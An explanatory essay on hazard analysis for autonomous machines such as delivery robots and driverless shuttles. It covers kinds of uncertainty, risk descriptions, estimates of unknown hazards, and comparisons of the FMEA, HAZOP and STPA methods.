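# Managing uncertainty in autonomous system decisions through hazard analysis and mitigation

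## Why machine decisions need their own safety analysis

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could hurt someone before it does. They list the conditions that could lead to harm, judge how likely and serious the harm would be, and change the design or operation where the risk is unacceptable. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and factory machines.

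An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions without a human approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, and insulin pumps that set their own dose. These machines base their choices on a model of the world that is incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a choice can injure someone even when every part of the machine works.

### Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting

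*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes an autonomous system as an agent that repeats four steps. It senses its surroundings with cameras, laser scanners or other instruments. In the second step, which the paper calls understanding, it combines the readings with prior information, such as a map, into a model of the environment. It then uses the model to decide how to respond, and acts by sending commands to a motor, a brake or a pump. The action changes the situation that the system senses in the next cycle.

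Safety analysts carefully distinguish understanding from deciding. A vehicle has to understand whether there is an object in its path, then decide what to do about it. For example, a driverless car may be about to enter a British roundabout as a cyclist comes round from the right. If the car's software fails to detect the cyclist and the car enters, the error is in understanding, because entering would have been correct on an empty roundabout. If the software detects the cyclist and the car enters anyway, the error is in the decision. A better camera would help only in the first case, even though both errors could cause the same collision.

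*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pure decision error, in which an insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but does not change the infusion rate. Errors of understanding can also include false detections. A car that registers a cyclist who is not there may brake sharply and be hit from behind.

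Hawkins and colleagues concede that the two steps can be hard to tell apart, but they prioritize the decision. They argue that a wrong picture of the situation may be a cause, but the decision determines whether the outcome is safe. Their descriptions of dangerous scenarios therefore include the real situation and the choice, but leave out what the software had detected. This is practical because an analyst can identify the dangerous choice, such as entering the roundabout when a cyclist is approaching, without first listing every reason why a camera might miss a cyclist.

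### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Osborne and colleagues tried their ideas on small robots that carry packages around a three-storey university building. One situation there is enough to explain the vocabulary. A robot approaches a blind corner, where its sensors cannot detect what is on the other side, and somebody is standing there.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In practice, this means a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is a robot travelling at full speed towards a corner that hides a person. A hazardous event is the first event in a sequence that leads to harm unless something stops it, in this case the robot running into the person. Severity is how bad the harm would be. For an indoor robot, Hawkins and colleagues suggest bruises or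 cuts if it hits an adult and broken bones if it hits a small child. A wet floor could make either injury worse because the wheels slip under braking.

Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. ISO/IEC break the probability into three parts:

- exposure to the hazard, which for the robot means how often people stand behind corners as it passes;
- the occurrence of the hazardous event, or how often the robot then hits them;
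- the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, for instance because the person hears the robot and steps back.

A mitigating action is a design measure or operational action that makes a hazardous event less likely or less severe. Designers can look for one by considering each of the three parts of the probability. A route that avoids blind corners lowers exposure. A sound and a light as the robot approaches give people a chance to get out of the way. Osborne and colleagues also require the robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second, about a fifth of walking pace, which leaves more time to stop and softens any impact. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk.

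The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work and for which its makers have argued that it is safe. For the robot, these include the corridors, doors, lift, floor surfaces and people. It is hard to decide how much detail the description needs. If it lists only "walls" and "doors", it leaves out the translucent ones that a laser scanner may not detect, but listing every property of every wall produces too many combinations to analyse.

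A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the robot's safety case, its makers would have to argue, among other things, that they have found the blind corners and that 0.25 metres per second is slow enough, and support both claims with tests or calculations. For cars, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that it takes a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and they must keep monitoring it after release.

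ISO/IEC use the word "safe" only for protection from recognised hazards, so the definition does not cover a hazard that nobody has identified. Many people take the word to mean protection from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of machines in which software senses and controls physical processes. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as natural variability in measurements and physical processes, and epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge.

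The delivery robot faces both kinds of uncertainty. Its depth camera gives a slightly different distance each time it measures the same wall. This scatter is aleatoric because further study of the wall will not remove it, though engineers can describe it statistically and leave a margin for it. Suppose also that somebody has left a bag against the side of a desk, blocking the robot's view and creating a blind corner that is on no map. The uncertainty about that corner is epistemic, as is the uncertainty about how slippery the floor is, because somebody could reduce either by checking.

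Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can make a risk estimate badly wrong. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it may not notice. Suppose the robot's software misses a person in one image out of a hundred, and the camera takes three images before the robot reaches the corner. If random noise causes the misses, independently in each image, the chance of missing the person all three times is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred is carrying something that never appeared in the software's training images, and that the software always misses such a person but detects everyone else. The chance of three misses is then one in a hundred. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, but in the second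 the robot is ten thousand times more likely to reach the corner without having detected the person.

Which of the two labels an uncertainty gets depends on the model and the person building it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatoric if not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also ties the distinction to the chosen model, because a richer model can account for variation that would be noise in a simpler one. For example, if part of the scatter in the robot's distance readings turned out to follow the angle of the sunlight, an engineer could add that angle to the model and predict that part of the scatter.

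*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the common shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that shrinks with more data. It identifies a form that no amount of data from normal use will remove, although a single observation from elsewhere would. If the laser passes through the translucent wall, for example, a million more scans of the corridor will look as empty as the first, but one reading from a different type of sensor could reveal the wall. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning and deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision being made and the loss it could cause.

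A safety engineer can probably keep the old labels and still account for the criticism by asking, for each uncertainty, which observation would remove it and whether the robot can make that observation before it reaches the corner.

### From a bad reading to a bad action

The bag against the desk shows how a sensing error can affect a robot's movement. The depth camera cannot measure the space behind the bag, so it returns no distances there. If the software treats missing distances as clear floor, its model of the environment contains an open corridor with nobody in it. Continuing at full speed is the correct decision for an open corridor, so the robot chooses it and the motors hold the speed. Then a person steps out. The robot brakes, but its stopping distance depends on its speed and on whether the floor is wet. The person may jump back or freeze, and either reaction gives the robot a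 new situation to sense. Khan and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which uncertainty in the estimate of the current state carries over into predictions, then decisions, and finally physical movement.

Simon Burton, writing as a director of vehicle safety at Robert Bosch in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, says that a car function can cause serious hazards even when its hardware is faultless and it runs exactly as specified. His example is Volvo's testing in Australia in 2017. Volvo had trained its system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths, but the system could not handle the way kangaroos move, and kangaroos account for 90% of collisions between vehicles and animals in Australia.

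Osborne and colleagues propose addressing the problem of the bag in the understanding step. The robot should compare how far it can see with how far it normally sees at that spot, and treat a shortfall as a sign of a temporary blind corner. The robot still can't see behind the bag, but its model now marks that area as unknown instead of as empty floor, so the decision step can respond by slowing the robot down.

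### What the rules and the operator used to do

Older safety engineering could rely on written rules and human operators, but autonomy takes both away. Osborne and colleagues explain that when conventional software made a decision, it followed rules that a human had fixed in the design, such as "if the pressure passes this value, open the valve". An engineer could read the rules before release and check what each would do. Human operators read the instruments, formed a mental picture of the situation and chose what to do, or oversaw the choices that the software suggested. Procedures, training and supervision were the main ways to make those choices safe.

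Without fixed rules, there is no complete list of decisions to review. Designers leave the system to work out the best action from its own model of the environment, and they cannot specify in advance every situation the model will have to represent in a busy building or street.

The loss of the operator matters most when something unexpected happens. A porter pushing a trolley who sees water on the floor, or a bag that hides the end of a corridor, slows down without a specific instruction. A robot does so only if someone has designed or trained it to. Osborne and colleagues therefore expect autonomous systems to have causes of harm that an equivalent machine under human control would not have. They based this partly on machine intelligence being typically very narrow, which was a fairer description in 2022 than it is now. A more capable system may well cope with the bag, but its makers would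 still have to show this before release. They never had to show it for the porter because everyone assumed that a person would use common sense.

When the rules did not fit a situation, the operator could step in, and when the operator misjudged, an automatic check could prevent the accident. An autonomous system in a complex setting has neither safeguard unless its designers build in a replacement.

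The contrast has limits. Osborne and colleagues accept that classical methods can still work for an automated passenger railway, where the operator controls the environment. People also misjudge corners, and Hawkins and colleagues treat autonomy as a trade-off between new risks and possible safety benefits.

Safety engineers respond by including the machine's decisions in the hazard analysis. They look for decisions that would be hazardous in some real situation, estimate the risk of each from its probability and severity, add mitigating actions where the risk is too high, and check what risk remains. If too much remains, or if a mitigating action has introduced a new hazard, they repeat the process. ISO/IEC recommend this procedure for all types of products, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation legally requires manufacturers to follow a version of it. The requirement also covers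 machines whose behaviour evolves by itself after sale, but only for hazards that were foreseeable when the machine went on the market.

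## What it means to treat uncertainty as a risk

To treat an uncertainty as a risk, an engineer has to name the harm it could lead to and assign a probability to that harm. People have argued for a century about whether it is always possible to assign one.

### Known odds and degrees of belief

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting past cases. He gave the example of a champagne producer, who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly what proportion will, and can enter the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike earlier ones that nobody has such a proportion to rely on.

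The delivery robot faces both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. An engineer can measure its depth camera's errors by pointing it at the same wall ten thousand times, but nobody has data on how often visitors to a newly opened building will leave a bag where it hides a corridor. On Knight's view, any probability that a hazard analysis gives the bag is made up.

The Bayesian reply draws on Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked out in the 1920s and 1930s how a probability can express a degree of belief. Suppose an engineer thinks 20 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the robot meets a hidden corner today. Her probability is then 0.2, even if no one has recorded how often the robot meets such corners. Her prices must be consistent, though. If she would also pay 90 pence for a ticket that pays £1 when the robot meets no hidden corner today, she would spend £1.10 on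 a pair that always returns £1. To avoid such guaranteed losses, her prices must follow the laws of probability. Someone can therefore assign a probability to any uncertainty they can describe as a bet, and revise it as new evidence arrives.

Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people do not behave this way. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain this, because anyone who thought red unlikely there should prefer the second urn when betting on black. These people care how well founded the odds are, which a single probability does not show.

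### The fourth part of a risk description

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, use a definition of risk that leaves room for this concern. They take it from the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, for whom the risk of an activity combines how uncertain its outcome is with how bad that outcome could be. Probability comes in only when an analyst describes the risk. The description that Gezer and colleagues build for a ship's route planner has four parts:

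- the hazardous events, such as a grounding or a collision;
- the severity levels;
- a probability for each pair of event and severity level;
- the background knowledge that the probabilities rest on.

The probabilities express a degree of belief given the background knowledge, not an observed frequency. This is a Bayesian interpretation, but the grounds for the probabilities are also recorded.

The record matters because equal estimates can change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that the robot stops too late at a certain corner at one in a thousand. The first has watched 19,998 passes and seen 19 late stops, while the second has watched 998 passes and seen none. Both use Laplace's rule, which adds one to the failures and two to the trials, and is equivalent to treating every failure rate as equally likely at the start. If the robot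 then stops late once in the next 100 passes, the first engineer's estimate rises from 0.0010 to 0.00104, and the second's rises to 0.0018. A manager who had only the original number would not have known that one of the estimates could nearly double after one late stop.

Background knowledge also includes assumptions. If the severity levels assume that there are no small children in the building, a school visit invalidates them, and the analyst will know which levels to withdraw only if she wrote the assumption down. Simulators also introduce hidden assumptions. Khan and colleagues cite work in which different simulators gave different results for identical driving tests, so a probability estimated in simulation depends partly on which simulator the engineers used.

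In the ship planner, the background knowledge includes the structure of a probabilistic network and the judgements behind its tables. Gezer and colleagues list as a limitation that the network does not express uncertainty about that knowledge, so the planner receives probabilities with no indication of how uncertain the judgements are. They also point out that the description covers only the hazardous events and severity levels the analyst chooses.

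### A full version on a campus shuttle

*Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024) applies the full proposal to WATonoBus, a low-speed shuttle on the ring road of the University of Waterloo's campus in Canada. According to the thesis, earlier research had no procedure for turning a qualitative understanding of uncertainty into numbers that a vehicle can use in its decisions.

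Zhang first identified the uncertainties by combining HAZOP, which applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function, with STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, including ones given when nothing is broken. Applying HAZOP to 11 functions revealed 35 possible malfunctions, which led to five primary hazards that could directly cause a crash. STPA connected the hazards to particular commands and the commands to their causes, so an engineer can trace a crash back to, say, an inaccurate sensor reading. Zhang then rated the five hazards across 135 operating conditions. Being unable to start a fallback strategy received the worst rating, ahead of steering or braking wrongly.

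Of the many uncertainties on these paths, the thesis quantifies one, the error in a pedestrian's detected position. Prediction, collision avoidance and path planning all depend on that position. A shuttle in traffic has no second source for a pedestrian's true position, but it does have a detailed map with the exact positions of stop signs and light poles. Zhang therefore measures how far the detection software misplaces the mapped objects and assumes that it misplaces pedestrians by similar amounts.

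A technique called polynomial chaos expansion turns these measurements into a formula for the expected error:

ê(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ψᵢ(x) ψⱼ(y)

Here x and y are the detected distances ahead and to the side, the ψ are standard polynomials that suit the distribution of those distances, and the c are weights that the software fits to the data. An engineer can read the result as the radius of a circle around the detected position that probably contains the pedestrian. Each distance zone has its own formula. When enough new measurements of signs and poles accumulate, the software refits the formula to a mixture of old and new data. In one example, after the weather changed from sun to snow, the best mixture was 20% of the old data and 60% of the new.

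In the last step, the error affects the decision. A Bayesian network estimates how a wrong position distorts the pedestrian's predicted path. An influence diagram, which adds choices and scores for their outcomes to such a network, compares stopping with going. It also selects normal driving, a lower top speed, or a lower top speed with a wider buffer around obstacles. Zhang reports that the method, with updated scores, improved safety in simulations where pedestrians behaved unexpectedly and on data from real drives in changing weather.

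The thesis shows that an engineer can trace one uncertainty from a hazard table to the brake. It also shows how much the resulting number depends on assumptions. The formula needs a detected position, so it gives no error for a pedestrian the software misses. A light pole is easier to detect than a person, and Zhang acknowledges that pedestrians are hard to detect because they look different from one another, move, and disappear behind things. The hazard analysis also assumes that the human operator on board can always take over.

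Zhang's thesis proposes to call the shuttle statistically safe in a scenario, with 99.7% confidence, if it passes tests within three standard deviations of the normal values. This claim needs particular care because 99.7% is the share of a bell curve that lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The figure describes only variation within a scenario already on the list, and only if that variation follows a bell curve.

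### Four responses, and a record of what nobody knows

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) adds a third kind of uncertainty, ontological, to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds. A model has ontological uncertainty when it omits a relevant part of the world and the people who built it are unaware of the omission.

Gansch and Adee illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with a universe of two planets, modelled as perfect point masses whose orbits Newton's laws predict exactly. If one planet is actually lumpy, the predictions drift. This uncertainty is epistemic, because better knowledge of the planet's shape would correct them. If there is a third planet that nobody knows about, refining the shapes of the first two will not help, and the astronomer has to rebuild the model. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred and suggest judging by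 how surprised people are when they observe the new behaviour.

They sort the responses to uncertainty into four groups, adapted from a scheme that computer engineers use for faults:

- *Prevention* stops the uncertainty from arising, through simple designs or a restricted operational domain. A robot that never enters the lobby does not have to cope with crowds there.
- *Removal* means learning more, through safety analysis before release or observation of the machine in use.
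- *Tolerance* lets the machine work safely in spite of the uncertainty, for instance with overlapping sensors or a detector that reports how unsure it is.
- *Forecasting* estimates how much uncertainty is left and how much more will turn up, which the makers need to know when they decide whether to release the product.

Gansch and Adee put prevention first because it makes the other measures unnecessary. They expect prevention and removal to fall short on open roads, so they want tolerance to deal with unforeseen situations. But they also write that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, since designers can build in only what they know. These positions are compatible if "unforeseen" means a new case of a familiar problem. Designers know that sensors miss things, so they can add a second sensor that may detect a translucent wall the first one missed. But a second sensor doesn't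 help if the car's software cannot make sense of an animal that hops. For such cases Gansch and Adee prefer removal during use, which means a machine has to encounter the hazard before anyone can learn from it.

Sometimes someone at a safety meeting already suspects a hazard. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a fictional safety meeting before a test flight. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile. The project managers know that the specification is missing but have never followed it up. A junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too many tasks to handle but keeps quiet, unsure whether it matters. Both concerns are lost when the meeting ends.

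The proposed method combines a checklist with a way of keeping records. The checklist draws on literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and is arranged under six factors: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. An analyst takes two things that affect each other, such as an engineer and the repair procedure he is supposed to carry out, and goes through the list for ways in which one could undermine the other, such as lack of expertise or complacency. The analyst records each plausible problem, even if nobody can yet say whether it is dangerous, and the team tracks it through the project. This turns an unknown uncertainty into a known one that somebody can investigate.

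The shuttle thesis contains a small example of an omission that such a record could reveal. Zhang lists geese among the road users that the shuttle must handle. The variables used to build the thesis's 135 operating conditions include pedestrians, cyclists, buses and traffic cones, but not geese, unless they count as large objects in the road. There may be a good reason for leaving them out, and a tracked entry could help a later engineer find it or notice that there wasn't one.

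Leong and colleagues tried their approach on a military architecture framework and a published aircraft safety assessment, and built it into STPA. They conclude only that it could plausibly increase the assurance that hazard analysis provides. They also warn against relying too heavily on the checklist, because it cannot contain every cause.

The survey of 186 studies by Khan and colleagues gives a rough picture of where researchers put their effort. A study could count under several headings:

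| What the studies deal with | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Whether the system meets its safety goals and specification | 89 |
| The environment | 53 |
| Incomplete or faulty models | 53 |
| Random variation | 48 |
| Whether the chosen scenarios cover what matters | 12 |

Of the survey's 16 categories, scenario coverage comes closest to the problem of unlisted hazards, and it gets the least attention. The figures measure how much attention each kind of uncertainty gets, mostly in software engineering journals and conferences, and don't measure how often it causes accidents.

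In 91 of the surveyed studies, uncertainty arises while the system is operating, in 35 during development or testing, and in 59 during both. An analysis that ends at release would therefore miss much of it. To address uncertainty, 40 studies use probabilistic or Bayesian models and 37 monitor the running system. One of the monitoring studies used more than 5,000 simulated drone flights to develop a detector that predicts unsafe states up to 50 seconds ahead. Khan and colleagues conclude that engineers typically manage, monitor and bound uncertainty without removing it entirely.

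### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality," covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed but the design or its performance is not good enough for the situation. Volvo's trouble detecting kangaroos is an example of this kind of problem. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO issued a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

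The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road | Low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Unfamiliar road paint that the software happens to read correctly | Kangaroos, before Volvo tested in Australia |

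Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and search for unknown ones. When a test driver first encounters a kangaroo, for example, that scenario becomes known and the developers can start work on it. Gansch and Adee, writing about the preliminary version, describe its aim as a sufficient reduction of unknown unsafe scenarios. To decide what is sufficient, someone has to judge how many unsafe scenarios are still unknown.

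### Hazards that are not on the list

Here the proposal meets its main objection, which is that an unknown hazard cannot have a probability. In the four-part risk description, the probabilities belong to the hazardous events that the analyst has chosen. A hazard outside that set does not have a probability of zero. It has no entry at all, and so no severity and no mitigating action. The Bayesian reply to Knight is no help, because an engineer can name a fair price only for a bet that she can describe. (Some engineers go further and deny that a software failure has a meaningful probability even when the hazard is on the list.)

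An analyst can be fairly sure that her list of hazards is incomplete, so she has good reason to add an entry called "something else", but she needs some basis for its probability. One basis is a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a test fleet meets 400 hazardous situations in 10,000 hours, engineers sort them into types, and 12 of the types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next hazardous situation will be of a new type is then about 12 in 400, or 3%. Types seen only once were nearly missed, so their share of the situations indicates how often unseen types will occur. With a hazardous situation every 25 hours, a new type should appear roughly every 830 hours.

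This estimate partly answers the objection, because it gives a combined rate for the unknown hazards without anyone having to identify them. It holds only while conditions stay the same, so an estimate from a fleet driven in Sweden doesn't apply in Australia. It also requires somebody to recognise each situation as hazardous. The estimate doesn't include severity, so the next new type of hazard could cause a scratched bumper or a death.

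A second method estimates the total number of hazards by comparing the lists of two teams of analysts. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams use the same checklist, their lists might share 28 hazards instead. The estimate then falls to about 43, of which they have found 42, and the analysis looks almost complete because both teams miss the same hazards. The warning from Leong and colleagues about checklists is especially relevant here.

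Safety margins do not require a probability estimate. A robot that slows to a fifth of its speed before a blind corner would have one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy in a collision there, so its designers do not have to predict who might be behind the corner or why. They do have to apply the margin to the right quantity, because a margin on speed does not help if the robot causes harm by parking in front of a fire exit. The shuttle's wider buffer has a similar limit, since it surrounds only the obstacles that the software has detected.

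A narrower operational domain exposes the system to fewer unknown hazards. The Waterloo shuttle drives on a single ring road at less than 30 kilometres per hour and does not have to obey traffic lights or change lanes to overtake. Each restriction removes a group of situations, including ones nobody had thought of, but makes the vehicle less useful. This is probably the strongest of the replies, because it does not depend on an estimate or on choosing the right margin. But the road is still open to the public, and a burst water main or a graduation procession can change it within minutes. The restriction protects people only if the shuttle or its operator notices that the road no longer fits the operational domain.

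## Finding the decisions that could cause harm

Engineers must identify a hazard before they can estimate its probability and choose an action to mitigate it. They have several methods for identifying hazards, which are easiest to compare on a single decision. For example, a driverless shuttle in Britain reaches a roundabout, where traffic from the right has priority, and must decide whether to enter or to stop and wait.

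Suppose a cyclist is coming round the roundabout in the left-hand lane. Cars in that lane usually turn off at the next exit, just before crossing the shuttle's path, and the shuttle's software predicts that the cyclist will too. But the Highway Code allows cyclists to stay in the left-hand lane even when they are continuing round. The shuttle enters and hits the cyclist. Its cameras had detected the bicycle, its computer ran without a fault and its motor responded correctly to the command. An analyst would want to find this case before the shuttle carries passengers, and some methods are more likely to find it than others.

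### FMEA

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in five steps. The analyst divides the system into parts, notes what each part is for, and lists the ways it could fail, with the cause and effect of each. She then scores the failures and chooses measures against them. She works upwards from the smallest parts, so the effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next, as in the first two rows of this table for the shuttle.

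| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect at the roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sends no usable image | Mud on the lens | Detection software misses the cyclist |
| Detection software | Misses the cyclist | No usable image | Shuttle enters as if the roundabout were empty |
| Brake | Applies too little force | Leaking fluid | Shuttle rolls past the give-way line |

FMEA works well for parts that break, wear out or come loose, because people who know the parts can usually say how they fail. But each row traces an effect to a single cause, so analysts can easily overlook an accident that requires two failures at once. The effect column is also hard to fill in for a vehicle that goes to many places. Failing to detect a cyclist does no harm when the shuttle is stationary but could kill someone at a roundabout. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, writes that FMEA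 has not proved particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider.

The cyclist in the left-hand lane is unlikely to appear in the table, because the prediction software did what its designers had specified. Sulaman and colleagues include a version of FMEA for software, in which a failure mode can be incorrect behaviour instead of a breakdown. An analyst using it could add a row for "predicts the wrong path", but the method would not lead her to consult the Highway Code.

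### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for plants where materials flow through pipes. A team, usually of five or six analysts with a leader, combines each thing the system is meant to do with a set of guide words. For example, combining "flow" with the guide word "no" gives "no flow", and the team works out its possible causes and consequences.

For a vehicle, the team goes through functions instead of flows. Hawkins gives separate guide words for perceiving, planning and acting, and suggests adding others where necessary. (Engineers have also written guide words for components that learn from data.) Some of his words, applied to the shuttle, give these deviations:

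| Function | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect road users | No | The software does not detect the cyclist |
| Detect road users | Non-existent | The software detects a cyclist who is not there |
| Select the road users that matter | Relevant, not | The software detects the cyclist but leaves her out of its plan |
| Accelerate into the gap | Too small | The shuttle creeps across the cyclist's path |

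The third row covers the cyclist in the left-hand lane. The team now has to explain why the software would leave out a cyclist it has detected. In doing so, they may well find the faulty prediction, especially if someone on the team cycles.

Combining every guide word with every function produces long lists. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied seven guide words to 24 functions of the components of a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. This gave 168 combinations, and by Hawkins's account they found 113 hazardous malfunctions.

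A deviation is a departure from what the designers intended, so a HAZOP team can overlook an intention that is itself unsafe. Suppose the designers decided that the shuttle may enter if the next vehicle is at least three seconds away, but three seconds is too short on a wet road. A shuttle that enters a three-second gap in the rain is unsafe, yet it has not deviated from the design. Someone on the team may question the figure, but the guide words do not require it. Hawkins adds that engineers have little guidance on interpreting the guide words for autonomous driving, or on including the vehicle's situation in the analysis.

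### STPA

According to *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the early 2010s. It is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every component meets its requirements. The method's handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. Unfolding the legs also normally set off those sensors, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software mistook the signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

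Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. In the first, the analyst decides which losses to prevent, such as injury to people, and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in some worst-case environment. For the shuttle, one hazard is that it does not keep a safe distance from other road users. The corresponding safety constraint is that it must keep that distance. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense, because it names a part and is only one possible cause. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name parts this early tend to overlook less obvious causes.

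In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram showing which people and components give commands, what they control, and what information comes back. The shuttle's decision software sends commands to the motor and brakes, and the cameras send back information about the road. A remote operator may be able to give commands to the software. Each controller in the diagram has a control algorithm, which is its way of choosing commands, and a process model, which is its current picture of the situation. A human controller's process model is what the person thinks is going on.

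The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation. There are four types, and the analyst checks every command against each of them. For the command "accelerate into the roundabout", the check could give:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The shuttle stays at the line when the way is clear, and a driver behind who expected it to go runs into it |
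| Given when unsafe | The shuttle accelerates when a cyclist is about to cross its path |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shuttle accelerates after the gap has closed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The shuttle stops accelerating halfway in and blocks the cyclist |

The same command can be correct or dangerous, so each entry has to include the situation. All four can occur when nothing is broken.

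In the last step, the analyst writes causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur. The shuttle might accelerate in front of a cyclist because the camera images arrive late, the control algorithm accepts gaps that are too short, or the process model contains a wrong prediction. The analyst also looks for safe commands that do not have the intended effect, such as braking on ice. The scenario with the cyclist in the left-hand lane involves a wrong prediction. STPA probably gives an analyst the best chance of finding this scenario, because it requires the analyst to consider how the process model could be wrong even if every part works.

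This step is also the hardest. Hawkins says it relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience and has no systematic procedure, and Berger finds the handbook's account of it rather vague. It can also produce a lot of material. For the lane-centring system, STPA produced more than 1,000 causal factors, which the engineers eventually reduced to 73 safety requirements. STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity, so analysts need another method to decide which causes to deal with first.

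The number of hazards an STPA team reports is a poor guide to how thorough it was. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes a project at the car supplier Continental that identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated vehicle. Continental's hazard count is probably so much higher because the team described its hazards in much finer detail.

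### FMEA and STPA on the same brakes

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. A year earlier, Sulaman and colleagues had pointed out that people who helped develop STPA had carried out the previous comparisons with methods such as FMEA. They therefore made their own comparison, using a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and a second applied FMEA using the same documents, without looking at the first researcher's results. The two analyses took about the same time.

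FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The paper counts 13 hazards found by both methods, 8 found only by FMEA and 9 found only by STPA, for a total of 30. Its detailed list of matches shows 11 found only by STPA, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two from FMEA. Only STPA identified unnecessary automatic braking after a false signal, while only FMEA identified a failed switch between automatic and manual braking and an attacker imitating a sensor. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for messages that arrive late or not at all. The two methods found about the same number of software hazards, and neither found any that involved human error.

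These results are evidence against the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. However, only one person applied each method, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the methods. Matching the hazards also took judgement. The researchers treated "incorrect input from object detection" as a hazard that only STPA found and "erroneous radar and camera" as one that only FMEA found, though the two look much alike. Counting such pairs as matches would make the overlap larger.

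*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) adds HAZOP, which was not part of that test, and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in a study of automatic emergency braking. It assesses how well each method suits autonomous vehicles and discusses combining them.

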